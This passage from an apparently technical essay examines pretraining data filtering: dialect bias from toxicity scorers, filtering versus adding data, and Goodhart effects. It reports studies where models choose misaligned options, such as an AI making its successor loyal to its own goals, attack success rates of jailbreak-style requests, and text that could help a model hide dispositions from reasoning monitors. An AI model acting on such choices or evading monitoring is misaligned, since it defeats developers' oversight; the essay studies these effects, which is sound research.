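These shares describe which language a model uses when it has no prompt. Someone who writes to the model in the dialect has already set the language, so how well the model handles the dialect matters more to them. If flags fall at random within the dialect, one filter raises a perfect model's total loss on a dialect document by $\ln(0.9/0.8)$, or about 0.12. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.0002 per token, which is too little to notice. A real model has to learn the dialect from examples, and it has a fifth fewer of them after one filter and two thirds fewer after five. If the scorer mainly flags the documents with the strongest dialect features, the model also loses the most informative examples.

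Filtering can therefore make the model less likely to use the dialect unprompted, and adding more data filtered the same way will not change this. It also leaves the model less dialect text to learn from, but this matters less as the corpus grows, because a third of a very large amount of dialect text may still be enough.

Labelling lets the model keep practicing on the dialect, but it may teach an unwanted association. A perfect model would learn that the flagged dialect documents are ordinary documents with a bad label, but a real model generalizes across all the text with that label, including the abuse, so it might respond more rudely to someone who writes in the dialect.

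### Models trained on filtered text

The most direct test of the filtering route is DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, which compared a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4 with models of the same size trained on filtered versions of C4. Filtering at the three Perspective thresholds mentioned earlier left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Filtering raised its loss by 0.17 on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 0.9 on documents that scored 0.5 or more. The larger increase is roughly the intended effect, while the smaller one is a side effect.

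The researchers then measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Of the four ethnic groups they compared, filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans).

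They also tested dialect, using 10,000 tweets that a detector had labelled as African American English and 10,000 that it had labelled as white-aligned. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on the first set and 4.77 on the second, so it gave the correct next token less than half as much probability in the African American English tweets. Filtering widened the gap. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. If web pages had the same rates, a filter at 0.5 would multiply the dialect's odds by 0.85, slightly worse than in the invented example, but the experiment used much lower thresholds.

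The researchers didn't train a model on a random subset of the text, so some of the damage could come from having less data. This effect is probably small. Each model trained on about 77 million sequences (300,000 steps of 256 sequences each), and the strictest filter left 78 million documents. If a sequence held about one document, the model hardly had to repeat any text. The researchers also saw no sign of overfitting.

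However, this evidence dates from 2021 and covers only one scorer, one corpus and one model size. Developers now use different scorers and train on far more text, so more text in any given dialect should remain after filtering. The effect probably has the same direction in current models, but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

Filtering also benefited the people it disadvantaged. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts and asked people to rate the continuations, the average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 after African American prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 after white-aligned prompts. With only 100 samples in each condition, the differences between the dialects are within the margin of error. But based on Perspective's scores, the filtered model had a 22% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts after African American prompts, compared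 with 14% after white-aligned prompts. Anyone relying on these scores alone would have concluded that the filtered model was still ruder to speakers of the African American dialect.

The scorer's errors also became more noticeable as the model improved. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the most strictly filtered model. Part of this rise is expected, because the filtered model produced less real abuse for Perspective to flag. One researcher read 50 continuations and judged 32% of them to be false positives and another 34% unclear.

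Measuring bias by loss can miss cases where the model stops writing about a group. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* illustrates this with a filter on a model's output that rejects text mentioning female actors. Suppose the filter lets through only one such text in 100 million. The model would then almost never write about female actors, but its loss on a document about one would rise by at most $\ln(10^8)$, about 18.4, which is 0.04 per token over 500 tokens. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore poor evidence of fairness, although a large gap is good evidence of bias. To detect this kind of bias, researchers have to count how often the model's output mentions each group.

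### Detoxifying a model that already knows the dialect

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make an already trained model, GPT-2 medium, less toxic. They finetuned it on harmless comments, steered its internal activity with a toxicity classifier (PPLM), combined its predictions with those of a smaller model (GeDi), or generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic. All four methods relied on the Civil Comments dataset, which Unitary also used for Detoxify.

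They measured *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 for tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mention minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on white-aligned English, and with GeDi at its strongest setting it was almost 400 times higher. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened with detoxification strength for every method they could measure this way. Some of the increase in perplexity for all groups comes from the difference between the tweets and the news comments used for detoxification.

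Crowdworkers found the same pattern when they compared each detoxified model's continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. Every detoxification method led to off-topic continuations more often when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect mistake harmless sentences for rude ones, and many rude comments are aimed at minorities, so words for those minorities appear disproportionately in text labelled toxic. A classifier learns both patterns, and the model learns them from the classifier. Because all four methods showed the bias, the researchers attribute it more to the labelled data than to any one method, and they expect models conditioned on labels to show it too.

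This experiment is only indirect evidence about pretraining. GPT-2's pretraining data already included the dialect, so the detoxification methods suppressed something the model had learned. A filter applied before pretraining prevents some of that learning. Of the four methods, finetuning is closest to a pretraining filter because it also trains the model on text that passed a toxicity test, but it uses far less text.

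Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and in other English dialects. During pretraining, the two versions of a text pushed the model's parameters in directions that differed more than those from two unrelated documents in standard English. Yang reads this as a sign that models find dialect text harder to learn from. The result also suggests that standard English text is a poor replacement for dialect text that a filter removes, even if it covers the same subjects. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of development, which would make a scorer's bias one cause among several.

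### Noisy labels and missed text

Most experiments with random error concern dangerous subjects, about which the developer wants the model to know as little as possible. Researchers usually test their methods on a harmless substitute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents.

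The classifier judges each token using the words on both sides of it. One version of the method leaves flagged tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. Replacing the tokens left the largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth when whole documents were removed.

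Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They then flipped a random share of its decisions and trained new models of up to 521 million parameters. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less once the labels were already bad. Random flips can remove ordinary text or let medical text through, but losing some ordinary text does little harm, so the missed medical tokens probably caused most of the decline.

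They found that a developer can compensate by flagging far more aggressively and training a larger model. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, and a large model learns what it needs from the remainder. The drawback was a higher loss on ordinary text at every level of aggressiveness.

This remedy for random errors can make systematic errors worse. Suppose the developer in the dialect example lowers the threshold until the scorer flags 40% of the dialect documents and 20% of the others. One filter now reduces the dialect's share to 0.075% instead of 0.089%, even though the ratio between the two flag rates hasn't changed.

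Finer labels may reduce the damage. If a filter masks only the insult in the survivor's passage, the insult stays in the model's context and the model still learns to write "I left in March" after it. That is close to what people want the model to learn from the passage, but Rathi and Radford tested filtering on medicine, where individual words identify the subject much more reliably than they identify abuse.

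They also tested whether a classifier can become more accurate than the one that labeled its training data. They had a small classifier label some text and trained a larger one on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the small one when the labels applied to tokens, but worse when they applied to whole documents. The token-level result is mildly encouraging, because a small classifier's mistakes are systematic as well as random. But a larger classifier may not correct annotators' prejudices about a dialect, since those prejudices are consistent enough for it to learn them too.

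In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoid depending on complete labels. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, such as one attention head in 32 and a few per cent of the other internal units. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved part. Text labelled as wanted trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, and unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

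Shilov and colleagues used children's stories in English and Spanish to try to produce a model that knew no Spanish, while leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Ordinary filtering did badly as soon as a few Spanish stories slipped through. Their own method reserves part of the network for Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, their 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, about 0.7% as many. With up to 40% unlabelled, the figure stayed between 0.5% and 2%. They found that unlabelled Spanish mostly updates the reserved part, presumably because that part already handles Spanish.

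The same mechanism could amplify a systematic error. If a scorer labels a fifth of a dialect as unwanted, the reserved part may specialise in the dialect and attract much of the unlabelled dialect text. Setting that part to zero would then remove more of the dialect than a filter would. This is a guess, because the experiments cover only Spanish and biology. Text that the scorer confidently marks as wanted would also be protected.

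In a second test, on Wikipedia, filtering out the biology articles made a 254-million-parameter model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, as if it had trained on those subjects with 7% less computation. The equivalent reduction was 38% with the reserved-network method and 67% when the neighbouring subjects were filtered out as well. A toxicity filter that removes testimonies like the survivor's could similarly weaken a model on family law or on advice for victims, even if it flags no page on those subjects.

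Given this evidence, a single mild filter seems less likely to stop a model from learning a dialect. If a model can pick up a language from a few stories that a filter missed, it should also be able to learn a dialect from the third of that dialect's documents that remain after five filters. It is unclear how far this holds at larger scales. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to learn more from the small amount of text that filters miss, citing research on deliberately poisoned data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, however, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening up to 1.8 billion parameters, although they say it could narrow in larger models.

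### Finetuning data as a rival explanation

Post-training could overwrite what the base model learned, so a developer might doubt that the scorer's errors and bias matter. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis that social bias in a pretrained model carries over to the finished system, which they call the bias transfer hypothesis, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

Researchers finetuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to guess people's occupations from 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and separately to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before finetuning, they changed the pretrained model's bias by adding noise to the model, applying a debiasing method, or replacing the model with a randomly initialised one. These changes hardly affected the finetuned models. Whatever the strength of the debiasing, the occupation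 classifier recognised surgeons whose biographies had used he/him about 1.3 times as often as those whose biographies had used she/her.

In a statistical analysis, the occupation classifier's bias was more strongly associated with the finetuning data than with the pretrained model's bias. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's relative success at recognising women in that occupation was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The pretrained model mattered more in the toxicity task than in the occupation task. A 10% rise in toxic mentions of an identity group raised false alarms about that group by 6.3%, and a large rise in the pretrained model's negative associations with the group raised them by 3.7%.

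Steed and colleagues changed the model's weights and embeddings but not its pretraining text, so they didn't test what happens when a filter removes a group's writing. Their results therefore don't show that developers of assistants would do better to clean their finetuning data than to worry about pretraining filters. They also warn that the results may not extend beyond classification or to bias against African American English. Their tasks involve unfair associations, such as the one between surgeons and men. A model that has read too little of a dialect lacks a skill, which finetuning can supply only if its data contain enough of the dialect.

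One of their results counts against the reassuring conclusion. They removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity task's finetuning data. A model without pretraining then lost almost all of its old pattern of bias, but the pretrained model kept its pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 between the biases before and after. When the finetuning data did not mention a group, the pretrained model relied on what it had learned from the web. An assistant's finetuning data probably leave out most dialects and many subjects, so the base model's habits may well persist there.

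This result applies to scorers too, because Unitary also made Detoxify by finetuning a pretrained model. A developer could remove every unfair comment about gay people from a scorer's training data, and the scorer could still flag the word "gay" because the pretrained model had learned how the web uses it. If the developer then filters a new corpus with that scorer, the bias passes from one base model to the next.

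## Judging a text and predicting what a model learns from it

Suppose a scorer had none of these biases and flagged exactly the texts people would not want a model to write. Filtering with it would still assume that a model is better for not having read those texts. This treats a text's *content*, such as whether it is abusive, false or badly written, as a guide to its *training effect*, the difference it makes to the finished model when the training data include it. Content is often a fair guide, but researchers have found text that scorers reject but that improves models, and text that scorers would accept but that makes models worse.

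### Rejected text that helps

Longpre and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2023. They filtered C4 with Perspective at five thresholds, the mildest keeping 98% of the text and the strictest 61%, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. Models trained on more heavily filtered text wrote toxic text less often but were worse at recognising it, even after finetuning on that task. Scores on question-answering tests also fell, by an average of 2.7% under the strictest filter, though losing so much text may explain this.

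They then reversed the filter and removed the 8% of C4 that Perspective rated least toxic. This time the question-answering scores rose by 1.7%, which the reduction in training data can't explain. A reversed filter also produced the model that best recognised toxic text on every dataset they tried.

These models had no training to make them polite. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards. Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Its internal state is a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or *entanglement*, of concept $i$ as

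$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that no other concept overlaps with it, and a value of 1 means that another concept lies along the same line. A developer who suppresses a heavily entangled concept also suppresses whatever overlaps with it. In a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 things to represent, the rare ones were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as the researchers added more examples. By analogy, a model that has read very little abuse may have no clean direction for it.

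Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan. They raised 4chan's share from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, kept C4 at about 20 billion tokens, and trained each version twice. To detoxify the models, they either put an instruction in the prompt or used *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. The number in brackets is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when an intervention damages the model.

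| Intervention | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without an intervention, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as the premise predicts. With any of the interventions, it was less toxic. But medium and strong steering also damaged it more than they damaged the clean model, so it's fairer to compare settings with a similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity of 8.2, well below the clean model's 19.8 with strong steering. On a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3 at the same settings, so the 4chan model no longer had an advantage.

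Toxicity after steering was lowest when 10% of the pretraining data came from 4chan. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. The pattern was similar after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. ToxiGen scores were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 as the 4chan share rose from 0 to 20%. After supervised finetuning, the 4chan posts changed the score by less than two points.

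Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of them against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both models.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that removing unsafe text could make a model easier to attack. They rated web pages for risk from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on either all the pages or only those rated 0. After post-training that included practice in refusing harmful requests, they finetuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals even though the problems are unrelated to safety. The *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, was then 38.8% for the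 model trained on all the pages and 43.8% for the model trained only on those rated 0.

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The gap is small, and a threshold of 0 also excludes pages with only a slight risk, so this experiment alone isn't strong evidence. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) got a compatible result in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which compared four ways of ordering similar data. The base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. But the two teams overlap and used the same risk ratings, so this is not an independent check.

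Larger improvements came from rewriting the risky pages. For example, a language model turned a photo gallery's entry for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding rewritten pages like this to the safe ones lowered the attack success rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational articles on why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. These gains show the value of new text about bad subjects, but they don't show that the original pages were good for the model.

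### Accepted text that harms

A quality score is meant to identify text worth learning from, but when Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality pages from C4, the resulting models wrote more toxic text. Removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxicity, so the effect on toxicity doesn't simply rise or fall with the score of the removed pages.

They also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Wikipedia and books had the two highest quality scores, but toxic output rose by 4.2% after they removed Wikipedia and fell by 6.2% after they removed books. The figure for books is uncertain, because about two thirds of the fall comes from one test, and the change on that test is smaller than its margin of error.

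A news story or film summary about an AI that deceives its makers contains no abuse and may be well written, so toxicity and quality classifiers are unlikely to reject it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training on such text affects how a model behaves when acting as an AI assistant.

The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. One option was what the AI's developers would want, and the other was *misaligned*, meaning it served the AI's own ends. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own goals.

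They drew 2,671 scenarios from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and had language models write thousands of documents about AIs facing each of these choices. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and generated no documents about them. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text of the models trained on them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

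| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that acceptable text can do harm. Models trained on data that included ordinary discussion of AI, most of which is presumably inoffensive, had a rate of misaligned choices 14 to 18 points higher than models trained with it filtered out. The filter was a broad list of keywords, so the experiment can't show which pages were responsible. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by 6 points on the article scenarios but not at all on the textbook ones.

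Documents about AIs that behave well produced the largest change. They closely resembled the article scenarios, so familiarity may explain some of the gain there, but the model improved almost as much on the textbook scenarios. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the researchers say their test measures tendencies rather than the ability to carry out a bad plan.

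Once the researchers had put all the models through the same post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, much as the 4chan posts helped only after detoxification. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still did best. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

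In these cases a reader could at least see what the text was about. That isn't possible with *subliminal learning*, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, they told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, then finetuned a second model on those numbers. The lists never mention cats, and a judge reading them would have found nothing to reject, but the second model sometimes picked up the obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, it would give answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

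Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It's unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Pretraining updates every parameter, so if this explanation is right, the effect may not occur there. Its experiments used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service finetunes models, which also makes the original GPT-4o results harder to explain.

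### Removing knowledge and removing dispositions

Filtering sometimes works as developers hope. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models knew much less about the dangerous topics than a model trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on unrelated tests.

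The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject when O'Brien and colleagues finetuned them on it for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much finetuning as models with the best post-training safeguards.

To reconcile this with the results of Maini and Li, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that *knowledge* differs from *propensities*. In their account, knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so removing that part removes the knowledge, whereas a propensity such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge. As a partial check, they tested some of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist finetuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones.

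The proposal fits several of the other cases:

- Li's clean model had read no 4chan posts, and its responses still scored 41.4 for toxicity.
- Recognising abuse is a kind of knowledge, and Longpre's toxicity filters weakened it, although in this case the developer would want to keep it.
- A liking for cats is a disposition, and in the subliminal learning experiment there was no document about cats to remove.
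- In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted unwanted traits in post-training data and tried to prevent a model from learning them. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits.

The discussion of AI fits less well. Filtering it out made misaligned choices less common on both sets of scenarios, and toxicity filters make models write less toxic text, so filters do change dispositions. But they seem to change mostly what a model does by default, and the change may not last when someone attacks or finetunes the model. Adding examples of the desired behaviour worked better than removing bad examples, at least in the experiments with Maini's rewritten pages and with the documents about well-behaved AIs.

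Filtering can also remove knowledge from a model without removing the disposition to use it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing each answer. A developer who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore undo much of the benefit of filtering.

Sometimes the two can't be separated. *Alignment Pretraining* gives the example of detailed text on how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Such text conveys knowledge, but it could help a model with bad dispositions hide them, so the researchers think filtering it may still be worthwhile.

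On this account, removing passages like the survivor's would weaken the model's understanding of her situation more reliably than it would stop the model from being cruel.

Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues added false information about dangerous biology to the last part of training, using a language model to rewrite real papers so that their claims were wrong. The rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge test instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that reading text that sounded like biology helped the models guess multiple-choice answers. A fact-checker would have rejected these documents and a developer trying to keep a model ignorant would have welcomed them, but neither judgement predicted the higher scores.

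### When the model reads the text

The same document can have a different effect depending on when it appears in training. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, adding Maini's rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, they trained each model only on safe pages. In one set of runs, they also included unsafe pages marked with a special token.

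With ordinary sampling, the base models that got this material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The researchers also used the special token to steer the output, discarding at each step the half of the candidate continuations after which the model was most likely to predict the token for unsafe text. With this method, the safest base model was instead the one that had seen the material from the start, perhaps because it had had the most practice predicting the token. Starting early may also have helped with facts, since that model answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages.

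A model that started earlier also read more of the new material, so timing and amount varied together. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. But amount could still explain the results, because a medium amount could be best regardless of when the model reads it. The benefit of 4chan posts didn't rise steadily with the amount either, and in that case the timing never changed.

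*Alignment Pretraining* has a clearer comparison. The researchers spread about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs throughout one model's training, and gave another model only 500 million at the very end. After post-training, the first model chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%, so about a tenth as many tokens had nearly the same effect when they came last.

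Filtering to remove knowledge seems to work better when it starts early. Rathi and Radford (*DETER*, 2026) found that a model learned more of the unwanted subject when they delayed their token filter.

### What a score would have to estimate

For filtering to be outer-aligned, a score would have to estimate a text's training effect. Let $D$ be the corpus, $A(D)$ the finished model that a developer gets by pretraining on $D$ and then applying their usual post-training, and $T$ a measure of the target, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request. The effect of a text $x$ is

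$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[T(A(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[T(A(D \setminus \{x\}))\big]$$

where $D \setminus \{x\}$ is the corpus without $x$ and the averages are over the random choices made in training. A developer who cares only about $T$ should keep $x$ if $\Delta(x)$ is positive and remove it if it is negative.

A content score depends only on $x$, whereas $\Delta(x)$ also depends on everything else in the formula, including the corpus. In Li's results with DPO, raising 4chan's share of the corpus from 5% to 10% lowered the toxicity score by 6.5 points, but raising it from 15% to 20% increased the score by 2.5 points. The added posts came from the same site in both cases, so scoring each post separately can't predict which effect adding them will have.

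Post-training matters too, because the 4chan posts made the untreated model worse and the steered model better. The choice of $T$ also matters, because Longpre's toxicity filters look good if $T$ is the model's own politeness and bad if $T$ is its ability to recognise abuse.

Computing $\Delta(x)$ directly means training the model again without $x$. Each pretraining run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Retraining 1,000 times, with a different group of documents left out each time, would take 20 million GPU-hours. The difference from removing a single web page would almost certainly be too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs.

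A developer could estimate the effect with less compute by using much smaller models, if the results carry over to large ones. Another option is *training data attribution*, which tries to identify the training examples that most influenced a given behaviour without retraining the model. *Alignment Pretraining* leaves attribution to future work, and suggests that its models would be useful for testing it because they differ only in the text about AI they were trained on.

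Another option is to measure effects for some groups of text and train a scorer to predict them for the rest. Longpre's results suggest this would be hard. Academic and biomedical text had some of the lowest quality scores, but a mild quality filter improved answers to questions in those fields by about 6%, more than in any other field. Books had some of the highest scores, but the same filter made answers to questions about books 2.2% worse.

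Li and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pretraining data empirically, judging it by the model they have after post-training. A developer can probably do this for a few broad kinds of text by training with and without each one. The scorer would then be used to classify documents into those kinds based on their content. The developer would still have to repeat the experiment after a large change to the corpus, the model's size or the post-training.

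## Goodhart effects when a score labels text instead of rewarding output

A scorer that predicts training effects fairly well across a corpus may still predict them badly among its top-ranked texts, which are the ones a developer keeps. This is a Goodhart effect, and the best-known cases come from reinforcement learning. There is a reasonable argument that labelling existing text is much safer, but the argument depends on how strict the labels are and how the developer prompts the trained model for text of the kind labelled good.

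### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model a regulator who cannot observe the goal $G$ directly, so the regulator measures a proxy $M$ and allows only states of the world in which $M$ is at least some threshold $c$. A developer who filters a corpus does the same with documents. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the link between $M$ and $G$ can weaken.

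In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose a page about a village football club gets a high score for quality, partly because it is well written and partly because it is laid out like an encyclopaedia entry. Such layouts will be more common among the top-scoring pages than in the whole corpus, so those pages will be good, but not as good as their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact proxy can avoid this.

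In the *extremal* kind, the proxy tracks the goal in its ordinary range but not at the extremes. Nait Saada and colleagues found something like this when they tightened their quality filter. Mild filtering made models better at predicting the reference set, but the strictest filtering made them worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

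In the *causal* kind of Goodhart effect, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rephrasing a page to sound like Wikipedia can raise its educational score. A developer who rewrote weak pages this way would get a corpus that scores higher but is no more educational than before.

In an *adversarial* Goodhart effect, someone with a different goal exploits the choice of proxy. For example, a seller of food supplements might learn that AI developers keep encyclopaedic pages in their training data, and publish its health claims in that form.

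Selecting text by a score threshold is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart effects. Causal effects also require someone to intervene, and adversarial effects require another party with its own aims. Reinforcement learning can involve all four, because training changes the model's text to change the score.

### The argument for labelling

The argument that labelling is safer than rewarding output rests on three claims. First, people wrote the training text without regard to the scorer, so any overrating is accidental. Second, the model only imitates the text that carries the good label, and training never rewards it for finding text that the scorer overrates. Third, the keep fraction limits how far selection can move the model away from ordinary text.

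Suppose a scorer overrates any text that ends with "I hope this helps!" A filter that uses the scorer will keep a few more pages with that ending. A model trained on rewards from the same scorer will eventually try the phrase, get a higher reward, and start adding it to everything.

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied why an optimiser that can create new things does worse than one that can only choose. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which happiness and beauty compete for limited resources. The true value is their sum, but the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, an optimiser that maximises the proxy ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, the same optimiser raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. Neth uses the second case to show that maximising a proxy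 is not always harmful, even in a model built to show the danger.

A model trained by reward can sacrifice one quality of an answer for another, for instance by filling the answer with polite phrases and leaving out the substance. A filter can only keep pages that already do this, and there may not be many.

The claim about authors fails for text that was generated or tuned to score well, a case the next section covers. We can test the other two claims here with arithmetic and experiments on reward models.

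### How hard a filter selects

*Selection strength* is how far selection by score moves the distribution of text from where it started, measured as KL divergence in *nats* (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For a filter it depends only on the keep fraction $k$. Every document that survives has its probability divided by $k$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_F \,\|\, p) = \sum_x p_F(x)\,\log\frac{p_F(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_x p_F(x)\,\log\frac{1}{k} = \log\frac{1}{k}$$

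Keeping 10% of the documents gives a selection strength of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats per document. By the equality shown earlier, a perfect model trained with one label per document has the same selection strength when a developer asks it for good text.

The number of nats measures how far selection moved the distribution, not whether the change was useful. Keeping only documents whose letter count is a multiple of ten would also apply about 2.3 nats of selection, without improving the corpus.

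The natural comparison is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. To get its selection strength, rank all the answers the model might write on a scale $u$ from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ has the density $n u^{n-1}$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best of } n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

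Picking the best of 10 answers gives 1.4 nats, less than a filter that keeps the top tenth, because about a third of the time none of the 10 answers is in the top tenth. Matching that filter takes about 26 answers.

| Method | Selection strength (nats) |
|---|---|
| Reweighting with Korbak's toxicity settings, one weight per document | at most 0.12 |
| Keeping 45% (the share of tokens in Beam's top nine tiers) | 0.8 |
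| Best of 10 answers | 1.4 |
| Keeping 22% (DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter) | 1.5 |
| Keeping 10% | 2.3 |
| Keeping 1% | 4.6 |
| Best of 1,000 answers | 5.9 |
| Best of 60,000 answers | 10.0 |
| Good label on each of 20 segments, half of all segments good | 13.9 |

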